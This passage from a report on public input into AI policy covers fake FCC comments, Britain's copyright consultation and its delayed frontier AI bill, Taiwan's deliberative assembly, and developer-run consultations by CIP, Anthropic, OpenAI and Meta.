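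People can also fabricate comments without a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. It paid marketing firms to find supporters, but most of the firms attached real people's names to comments those people had never seen. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about this. A 19-year-old student sent another 7.7 million comments, against repeal, under invented names.

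The Commission repealed the rule, but it had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, so there is little reason to think the fake comments caused it. They did undermine the genuine comments, because officials who know that most comments are fake have an excuse to ignore all of them.

A language model mainly removes signs that might help investigators recognise such a campaign, such as repeated phrases. It might also give fabricated comments an advantage when another model reads them, because it can produce long, confident policy prose on request, while an angry person may send only one line. Mahajan found that coverage was higher for longer responses and for those with an assertive tone, using words like "must" and "essential".

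Checking each respondent's identity would stop most invented names but would also deter people with reason to fear being identified, such as employees criticising their own company. Fabricated comments do less harm where officials judge comments by their content instead of counting them, since even a fabricated letter can contain a valid correction to a draft.

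## Britain's copyright consultation and its missing frontier AI bill

Between 2024 and 2026 the British government asked the public whether developers should be free to train AI on copyrighted works without permission, and dropped its preferred answer after most respondents rejected it. In the same period it promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", models. By spring 2026 it had published neither a draft bill nor a consultation on one, and there was still no bill in December.

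### What the government proposed on copyright

To train a generative model, a developer copies huge numbers of texts, images or recordings. The government has concluded that developers who do this in Britain without the owners' permission probably infringe copyright at several stages, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). But the large developers mostly train their models in other countries.

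The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government wanted copyright owners to control their works and charge for them, developers to have easy and lawful access to large amounts of material, and everyone to know more about what goes into a model. It offered four options and said it preferred the last. The table, with figures from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows how people who used the online form chose between them.

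| Option | Online responses in favour |
|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1. Strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2. Let developers mine any work for data | 0.5% |
| 3. Let developers mine works unless the owner opts out, with measures on transparency (the government's preference) | 3% |

The remaining 1.5% gave no preference. "Mining" here means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material, which includes training a model.

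At present, a novelist can refuse to let a developer copy her book without having taken any steps beforehand. Option 3, the opt-out, would have allowed the copying unless she had reserved her rights in a form that developers' software could recognise. Many respondents from the creative industries called this impractical.

### Who responded

The UK government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the online form and the rest by email, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The percentages cover only the online responses. Many of the emails named no option, though officials found much the same opinions in them.

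More than 3,000 responses, which the department described as "just under a third" of the total, followed templates that organisations had circulated, but they do not account for the result. Even if a full third of all responses had followed a template, and all of those had come through the online form and backed option 1, removing them would still leave option 1 with about 81% of the online responses.

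After the consultation closed, the government promised that a human would read every response without using AI, and about eighty officials read them. They recorded the themes in each answer and noted which policies people often supported together. For example, respondents who wanted licensing often also wanted developers to disclose what they had trained on. Canada's ministry, by contrast, used language models for most of this work.

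Creators had the strongest reason to reply and did so in large numbers, as the department acknowledged, so the 88% does not measure public opinion. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured option 2 or 3. But some AI developers and researchers objected to option 3, the government's compromise, even though it was supposed to help them. They argued that an opt-out would not make Britain competitive because other countries had looser rules.

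### The artists and the House of Lords

Musicians campaigned publicly while officials collected responses. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped After Paul McCartney* (2026) names McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa as the campaign's leading figures. "You're supposed to protect us," McCartney told ministers through the BBC. "That's your job." In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, released a silent album in protest, and hundreds of artists signed an open letter.

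Opponents also had an opportunity in Parliament, where the government was trying to pass a bill on data use. Copyright came to dominate the bill's final stages, although the bill did not set out to regulate AI. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* recounts how the Lords and the Commons sent it back and forth, a procedure known as "ping-pong". Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes the settlement as a compromise in a dispute over transparency and AI companies' use of copyright works. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026, and a progress statement before then.

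### Why the government dropped its preference

The government published the report on the day of the deadline and announced that it no longer preferred option 3. It cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries. The American, Australian and Canadian governments never explained so directly how comments had affected their final policies. The objection to option 3 therefore reaches the top of the four-step scale, "changed the decision". That rating is uncertain, because a minister would probably rather credit a consultation than a campaign by pop stars or a revolt in the Lords.

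The responses are hard to separate from the campaign, since campaigning organisations wrote the templates. *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) treats the lopsided result as a sign of the campaign's success. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in March that the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected" the plan, which they had done in both their consultation responses and the newspapers. The consultation probably gave ministers detail that the silent album could not, including the complaint from some developers and researchers that option 3 was too restrictive.

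Parliament's influence is the easiest to trace, because the Act listed subjects for the report to cover and the report has a section on each. But the Act left ministers free to keep option 3. The votes in the Lords explain why the government had to state a position in March 2026, while its choice of position owed more to the consultation responses, the campaign and the economic evidence.

The economic evidence for a copyright exception was weak. The government admitted it did not know whether changing copyright law would bring much AI investment to Britain, or how much the country would gain from that investment. Since the case for an exception rested largely on attracting developers, this uncertainty was a good reason to hesitate even without any protest.

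The government cited the growing number of lawsuits, especially in the United States, as a reason to wait, but the courts had not settled the question. The main British case, which the picture agency Getty Images brought against the developer Stability AI, did not decide whether training on unlicensed works is legal, because by the time of the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that claim. In 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that Stability was liable for bringing a model trained abroad into the country. Getty took this point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), and the law firm Lewis Silkin did not expect a judgment before 2027.

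### What the objectors did not get

Nearly nine in ten online respondents had asked for stronger copyright, but the government did not adopt that option either. For now the law stays as it was, which only 7% chose. Most of the objectors presumably prefer this to option 3, but they have no guarantee that it will last. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted after the March report that all the options were still under consideration.

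Copyright owners' most important unmet demand was a legal duty on developers to disclose what they train on. Without disclosure, an author may never find out that a company copied her book, so she can neither sue nor ask for a fee. The government agreed that transparency helps owners assert their rights, but proposed to monitor other countries' rules and develop "best practice" with industry, which might inform legislation later. In May 2026 Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, welcomed the end of the opt-out plan but objected that best practice alone would not "drive compliance or enable robust enforcement" (Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*).

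Little had changed by the end of the year. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a disclosure duty, and on 27 August the government responded by referring to its review of best practice. After Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, it was no longer clear which department was in charge of AI and copyright, and in October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to a minister to ask. In the letter, published as *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked when the government would open the consultation it had scheduled for the summer on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's voice or face. According to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026), Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett reported in December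 that creative industry bodies still wanted compulsory disclosure and that technology companies were still lobbying for a copyright exception.

### The promise to regulate frontier AI

In July 2024 Starmer's new government set out its plans in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. It said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", but did not say what the requirements would be, when they would start or who would enforce them.

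Many people in Westminster expected a draft bill by the end of 2024. None appeared, and neither did a consultation that the government had signalled in late autumn 2025, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a spring 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly. Its author was not neutral, since he had introduced an AI bill of his own, but he was right that neither document had appeared. He also noted that the government itself had indicated that frontier AI needed new legislation.

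In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave several of the government's reasons for waiting to legislate, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety* reports. The government's AI Security Institute already tested most leading Western models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Existing regulators dealt with AI in their own fields, and ministers believed this left more room for innovation and growth than a law like the European Union's. Narayan said the government would consider regulation if these arrangements stopped protecting the public.

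The agreements give Britain access that few countries have, and a badly drafted law might make developers less cooperative. Most of the companies are also American or Chinese, so Parliament has limited power over how they train their models. But access that depends on goodwill can end without notice. The Trump administration at one stage blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and Narayan announced in October that British testing had resumed. A British law could not have overruled Washington, but it could have stopped companies from offering an untested model in Britain.

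### The calls for a bill in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the report of an inquiry that began in July 2025. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. The report describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee heard about harms including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason.

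The committee found that large developers can too easily pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to prevent harm. It wanted an AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and create a new regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, explain that this regulator could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that a single body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services.

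Such a bill would go well beyond the 2024 promise, which concerned only the most powerful models. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced a much narrower bill that month, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban "superintelligence", defined as AI that could seriously damage national security by circumventing or disabling human authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). It was a private member's bill without government support, and such bills rarely become law.

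Two days after the human rights report, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan to ask about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not name a bill or give a date.

At the Labour Party conference, Narayan gave a more surprising reason for not legislating, which was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The government was now citing copyright restrictions as a protection against dangerous AI, less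 than two years after proposing to loosen them.

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed works risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid the training as such, and a developer who pays for licences may train any model. Copyright restrictions also don't depend on how dangerous a model is, so they would hinder a harmless model trained on copied novels but permit a hazardous one trained on licensed data. They also do little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

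Narayan sounded more willing on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the Lords, to cover serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). She said that even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services that were attacked.

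On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own findings in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. By late November the government had also responded to the human rights committee. It did not commit to an AI bill or a statutory regulator, and said it would keep the present framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

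On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that humans must keep control of AI, and named four principles: control, transparency, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He said he was intervening because of conversations with the AI Security Institute, other leaders and AI companies, and that some of the companies had told him governments needed to act (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Developers seem to have helped move the subject up the prime minister's agenda. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a new cabinet committee, plans to negotiate an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and a promise to pass the cyber security bill, but it does not mention a frontier AI bill.

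### Why the outcomes differed

Musicians and authors could point to the songs and books that companies had copied, and their unions and trade bodies knew how to run a campaign. In an earlier survey by Collett, 51% of British novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Hardly anyone has a comparable personal stake in a frontier AI bill. If a company lost control of a powerful model, everyone might be harmed, but no profession is losing income because the bill is missing. An Ada Lovelace Institute poll found that 89% of people support an independent regulator, though this does not show that many would change their vote to get one.

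Organisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the same artists, with the same famous supporters, failed to get a transparency duty. They could stop the government from changing the law in developers' favour but could not make it pass a new law that developers opposed. The government gave people who wanted a frontier AI bill much the same response as it gave the artists on transparency, offering voluntary cooperation and promising to keep the matter under review.

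The government left copyright law unchanged and did not legislate on frontier AI. This suited the artists fairly well because they were defending an existing law. Supporters of a frontier AI law needed a new one, so they got nothing. I think this explains more of the difference in outcome than the size or skill of the two campaigns.

Publishing a specific plan on copyright also helped the plan's opponents, who could reject it on the consultation form, while peers could amend the data bill. On frontier AI, there was no clause that developers could call unworkable or campaigners could call weak. Sobel's bill and the committees' recommendations partly filled this gap in autumn 2026, but ministers can let a backbencher's bill run out of time, whereas they needed the Lords to pass the data bill. The cyber security bill, the only one in which the government has offered to legislate on AI incidents,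 may give peers similar leverage.

A published draft would not have guaranteed a law, since Australia's government published its guardrails and still dropped them. The British government's reasons for waiting may be sincere, but they don't explain the delay very well. The AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, already depended on voluntary cooperation when ministers promised legislation in July 2024, so it is hard to see why they promised a law if voluntary testing made one unnecessary.

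## Citizens' panels and consultations run by developers

Most of the people who answered the consultations in Britain, Canada and the United States volunteered, whereas the organisers of a mini-public choose whom to ask. Since 2023, governments, non-profits and AI developers have all run exercises of this kind. The developers asked about rules for their own models rather than about laws, but where a country has no law on chatbot behaviour, the company's rules are the only ones that apply.

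### How organisers build a panel

Recruitment usually starts with a random draw. For an online assembly on 23 March 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 1,760 people gave valid replies, and the organisers selected from these to match the population by sex, age and region. Of those selected, 447 attended.

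Random invitations did not remove self-selection, because fewer than one in a hundred people replied. About 88% of the participants had a degree, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The organisers weighted the answers by sex, age and region, which does not correct for differences in education or computer use.

Participants then need a briefing. In Taiwan, the project team wrote a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, consulted seven academics and experts about it, and made two short videos.

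The participants met in 44 groups of about ten. Taiwan used software from Stanford University, rather than the usual facilitator, to stop one person from dominating. The software queued the speakers, timed them and prompted the quiet ones. The groups chose questions to put to eight experts in fields such as computer science and law.

Members of a citizens' jury or a Danish consensus conference finish by writing recommendations together. Taiwan instead used Deliberative Polling, Stanford's method, in which participants answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion. Participants don't have to agree, and researchers can measure how opinions changed. However, the organisers write the proposals, and participants can only rate them.

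Finally, someone with the power to act has to promise to respond. Taiwan's ministry commissioned its own assembly, but many panels have no such sponsor.

### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. That same week, Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for people to have a say over how organisations use data, convened about a dozen people from across England. They questioned experts, discussed their own experience, attended the AI Fringe (a programme of public events alongside the summit) and followed news from the summit.

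Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists the panel's recommendations, beginning with a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. The summary of findings in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) also covers the use of AI in critical roles, such as judge and juror. Members wanted future public involvement to address values as well as technology, and wanted the people in charge to learn to listen to the public.

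The panel had presented its recommendations by 3 November. The governments at the summit published their joint declaration on 1 November, so the panel could not have influenced it.

Connected by Data arranged an independent evaluation, due later that month, to inform its final write-up. An evaluator can find out within three weeks whether members thought the process fair and what they learned, but evidence of an effect on policy takes much longer to appear. In one recorded later use of the panel, a researcher who presented a review of evidence about AI in Parliament wrote that the review had "benefited enormously" from the panel's input (University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions*). The panel therefore contributed to the evidence politicians heard, but that is not the same as changing a decision. The panel's main recommendation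 has no recorded effect on policy, and the prime minister did not name the panel among his influences when he announced in 2026 that he would seek an international agreement on AI.

### Did Taiwan's assembly produce a law?

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister in 2024, makes the strongest claim that a citizens' panel on AI led to a law. Fraudsters had been running adverts with AI-generated images of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Tang's website, the citizens' assembly came up with three measures: label unsigned adverts as probable scams, hold platforms liable for losses from deepfakes, and slow down the services of platforms that do not comply. Tang said in a talk that these "were not my ministerial ideas" but the people's. According to the website, 85% of the assembly agreed, the law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation adverts on Taiwanese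 social media had fallen by 94% by 2025.

Taiwan does have such a law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that the act explicitly brings advertising platforms under regulatory oversight. The assembly's role in the law is much less certain.

The assembly's official subject was information integrity, not fraud. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics. One was whether platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision, and the other three were about how platforms should use AI against false information. Tang also described the assembly as a discussion of information integrity four days after the event, in a conversation published by archive.tw (2024).

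The government was also working on fraud before the assembly met. It had adopted an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice. In April 2023 the Cabinet approved amendments to three laws (Tseng and Huang, *Executive Yuan passed draft amendments to “Three Anti-Scam Laws”*). By that October, platforms faced a fine of NT$120,000 if they did not remove a suspected scam investment advert within 24 hours of a police notice (Taipei Times (2023)). On 7 March 2024, sixteen days before the assembly, Tang urged legislators to pass amendments on electronic signatures to make impersonation harder (Taipei Times (2024)).

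The Cabinet approved the draft fraud act on 9 May, 47 days after the assembly. Tang presumably means this approval when speaking of regulation "only two months" later, though the legislature did not pass the act until 12 July. The draft also covered e-commerce, payment companies and online games (Taipei Times, 2024). The final act allows up to ten years in prison for frauds worth NT$5 million, about US$154,000 (Focus Taiwan, *Anti-fraud act clears legislative floor*, 2024). Officials had probably begun drafting before the assembly met, since they could hardly have produced such a broad bill from scratch in seven weeks.

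The table compares the main measures with the poll results that the ministry published.

| Measure | Closest result in the published poll | Other likely origins |
|---|---|---|
| Verify who is behind an advert | None | Tang's support for electronic signatures before the assembly |
| Label AI-generated images of people in adverts | 90% wanted platforms to make users label AI content, and 88% wanted automatic labels | Labelling tools that companies already had or were about to introduce |
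| Hold platforms liable for victims' losses | None on losses, but 86% supported large fines for misusing AI | Existing fines for scam investment adverts |
| Slow down or restrict platforms that break the rules | None on platforms, but 84% wanted to suspend AI systems that broke information standards | Not known |
| Longer prison sentences for fraud | None | The anti-fraud strategy of 2022 |

Even the close matches are weak evidence, because participants agreed with almost everything. After deliberation, 85% said platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity and 86% said the government should, although only one of them can have the primary responsibility. Participants did not have to choose between proposals, so a large majority for one does not show that they preferred it to the alternatives.

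The changes in opinion after the discussion are more informative. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points to 56%, presumably because participants heard arguments against it. Support for penalties also fell, by 4.4 points for fines and 6.9 points for suspending AI systems.

The ministry's summary gives 85% as the share who thought platforms should regulate themselves better and take primary responsibility, and it does not mention a vote on Tang's three measures as a package. The three ideas may still have come up in the discussions, since Tang says that software combined the groups' proposals the same day, and the ministry's report describes the discussions only in general terms.

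The ministry claims less than Tang does. It writes that the results "correspond" to the draft act, and singles out the duty to disclose deepfakes of people in adverts as "in line with public expectations". On the four-step scale, the assembly possibly changed the text on labelling. It may also have made the bill easier to pass, because a minister who can cite 447 citizens is harder to accuse of censorship. But the decision to legislate against fraud almost certainly did not depend on the assembly.

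Tang cites unnamed "official sources" for the 94% fall, and describes it sometimes as a fall in impersonation adverts and sometimes as a fall in deepfake investment scams. If the figure is right, the law and its enforcement may have caused the fall, but that would not show where the law came from. Fraud in general remained enough of a problem that legislators increased the penalties again in December 2025 (Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025)).

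### Turning worries into tests

Taiwan's ministry was a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that designs ways for the public to influence new technology. In June 2023 CIP asked 1,000 Americans, representative by age, sex, income and region, what was needed to keep the public safe from AI. It hoped to turn their answers into evaluations, which are tests that developers can run on a model. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would attend a round table, consider the report and respond to it.

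*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a vote in which each participant saw two statements at a time and picked the more important one, or added a new statement for others to vote on. Software scored each statement by how often it was chosen over the others. Choosing between statements forces people to set priorities, which answering a list of agree-or-disagree questions does not. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including all of the top five, and CIP wrote the other 92.

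The top-ranked statement, with a score of 67, warned against relying on something people do not understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. A proposal to "get rid of regulations" and let AI "run wild" came last. CIP concludes that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The ranking supports this only loosely, because someone could reject such an extreme proposal and still oppose most of the rules a legislature might pass.

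CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific danger, including misuse. This was awkward for a project about testing models, because testing a model cannot show whether its developer is accountable to anyone.

Overreliance was easier to turn into tests. CIP defined it as people leaving decisions to a model, accepting its answers uncritically and neglecting other sources. It suggested tests such as measuring how often people believe a false claim from a model compared with the same claim from a person. At the round table, one of the six participants compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which had made people stop memorising routes. She saw herself becoming reliant on chatbots in the same way.

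The report's six recommendations were that companies should monitor the effects of their models after release, develop tests for overreliance, publish evidence that they enforce their own usage policies, share data on how people use the models, explain the technology better, and create lasting ways for the public to contribute.

In its reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and listed related work it was already doing, but it did not announce a new test or a date. It said it was committed to research "aligned with" the recommendations, but did not say whether it would publish usage data or evidence of enforcement. The point about overreliance therefore counts as "answered", while most of the others were only "acknowledged".

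### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft another, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI.

Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Polis groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements that every group supports. It does this by multiplying the share who agree in each group. Suppose one group has 700 members and another 300 (the numbers are invented):

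| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 |

More people agree with A, but B scores almost twice as high because the small group also accepts it. The method protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also discards the questions that divide people most, which are often the ones that most need a political decision.

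Anthropic turned the successful statements into principles, which overlapped with its own constitution by about half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The company then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who tried them found them similarly helpful and harmless. On a test for stereotyping, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, race and disability.

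Tang described the result as "the people's AI" in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The experiment suggests that public input need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public writes better principles than staff do, because the two lists differed in wording and emphasis as well as authorship, and any of these differences could have affected the bias scores.

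When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to its constitution, and that the principle came from this research. This counts as "changed the text", and Anthropic itself named the source, which governments in the earlier cases seldom did. Anthropic did not replace its constitution with the public's, and it kept control over which statements became principles, how to word them and which model to sell.

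### OpenAI's grants and Model Spec

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave. The teams chose their own participants and methods, so there was no single vote. OpenAI said from the start that the results were not intended to bind its decisions. It later set up its own team to continue the work.

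In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from different countries for views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants compared possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their preferences. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by the Model Spec and looked at where this ranking differed from the participants'. It reported that participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed, did not adopt other suggestions, and published the data.

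This design has an advantage over asking for general principles. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be "fair", but people discover what they mean by it only when they have to choose between two answers about abortion or immigration. The disadvantage is that it limited the discussion to what was in the company's existing document, so participants could object to a particular answer but had no say in whether OpenAI should release the model.

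### Meta's community forums

Meta has held its community forums with the same Stanford laboratory that worked on Taiwan's assembly. In October 2023, a forum of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and how human they should seem. They deliberated in small groups, questioned experts and answered a questionnaire before and after. Unlike participants in Anthropic's project, they did not write the proposals or vote on one another's statements.

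Majorities in Meta's forum accepted that chatbots could behave like humans and remember earlier conversations, as long as users knew about it. This result suited Meta, which wanted to build such chatbots. It is hard to name any feature that Meta changed because of the forum, and the company kept the final decision on every feature.

In 2025 Stanford extended the format to several companies at once, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Participants in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as making purchases. A joint forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the questions to its own product, but each company still decides for itself what to do with the answers.

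### Legitimacy without power

Critics object that a developer gets credit for listening without giving up any control. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). The objection applies Arnstein's complaint about tokenism to companies.

CIP's exercise gives the critics some support. Recruiters told participants that they would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. Moderators then removed statements that CIP could not act on, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing it was reasonable in a project about designing tests. But if organisers exclude people who reject AI, the company will hear only from those who accept that it should exist, and its supporters may later cite the result as the public's view.

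Defenders of these panels and consultations usually argue that a company can act on the results much faster than a legislature can. Anthropic added its principle on disability less than five months after publishing the experiment, and OpenAI announced its changes to the Model Spec together with the survey results. Australia's government, by comparison, spent more than two years consulting on binding rules and then dropped them. A company can also ask about details that a parliament is unlikely to debate, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request.

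Developers' speed is a smaller advantage over legislatures than it seems. Taiwan's legislature passed its fraud act 111 days after the assembly, although most of the preparation had probably been done by then. A company that can add a principle in a few months can also remove it as quickly, without a vote or breaking any law.

The developers also risked little by making these changes. Adding a principle or rewording a passage does a company little harm, whereas publishing evidence of misuse could embarrass it and delaying a model could lose it customers. No developer in these exercises accepted a result that clearly went against its commercial interests. Critics would have a much weaker case if one had. A developer could answer these critics by specifying, before it consults the public, which results it will carry out even if it dislikes them.

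Panels run by governments, like those run by developers, do not transfer power to participants. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* describes such processes as complementing representative government rather than replacing it. A minister can ignore a panel as easily as a chief executive can, but voters can remove the minister's party at the next election, while participants in the developers' exercises can do little more than switch to another chatbot.

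## The 2023 warnings from developers and what governments did

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned that AI might cause human extinction. By the end of that year, Britain and the United States had announced institutes to test advanced models, seven American companies had made safety promises to the White House, and 28 countries had met in England to discuss the dangers. Some of this was under way before the warnings, so they did not prompt all of it.

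### The order of events

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 24 April | Britain gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 16 May | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies to a US Senate subcommittee |
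| 24 May | The heads of the three developers meet the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak |
| 30 May | The same three sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 7 June | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement and announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
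| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The first warning came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, and was addressed to the developers. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also proposed government measures including new regulators, oversight of large concentrations of computing power, and legal liability for harm. It has gathered 31,810 signatures.

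The second warning was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

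The heads of the laboratories signed the extinction statement rather than the pause letter, and a prime minister later quoted it. Unlike the letter, which made a proposal, the statement only expressed a concern, so developers could sign it and governments could endorse it without committing to any action or policy.

### What Britain had already planned

Sunak met the developers six days before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have prompted the meeting. It also didn't introduce him to the idea of extinction risk, since UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) reports that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The report doesn't say who raised the subject.

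Britain had also decided to fund advanced models before any of the warnings, mainly because it feared falling behind. The AI Council's *The UK Foundation Models Opportunity* (2023) reports that in December 2022 the Council, which advised the government, had urged rapid action to build national capability. Tech Monitor reports that one of its members, Adrian Joseph of the telecoms company BT, told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race". The government announced the taskforce nine days before the pause letter.

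The taskforce's purpose changed after the warnings. In April, the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* emphasised economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" capability. The money was to fund infrastructure for foundation models and buy models for public services. By 18 June, when the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* introduced the new chair, safety research before the summit had become a key focus. Developers had also agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, the taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November.

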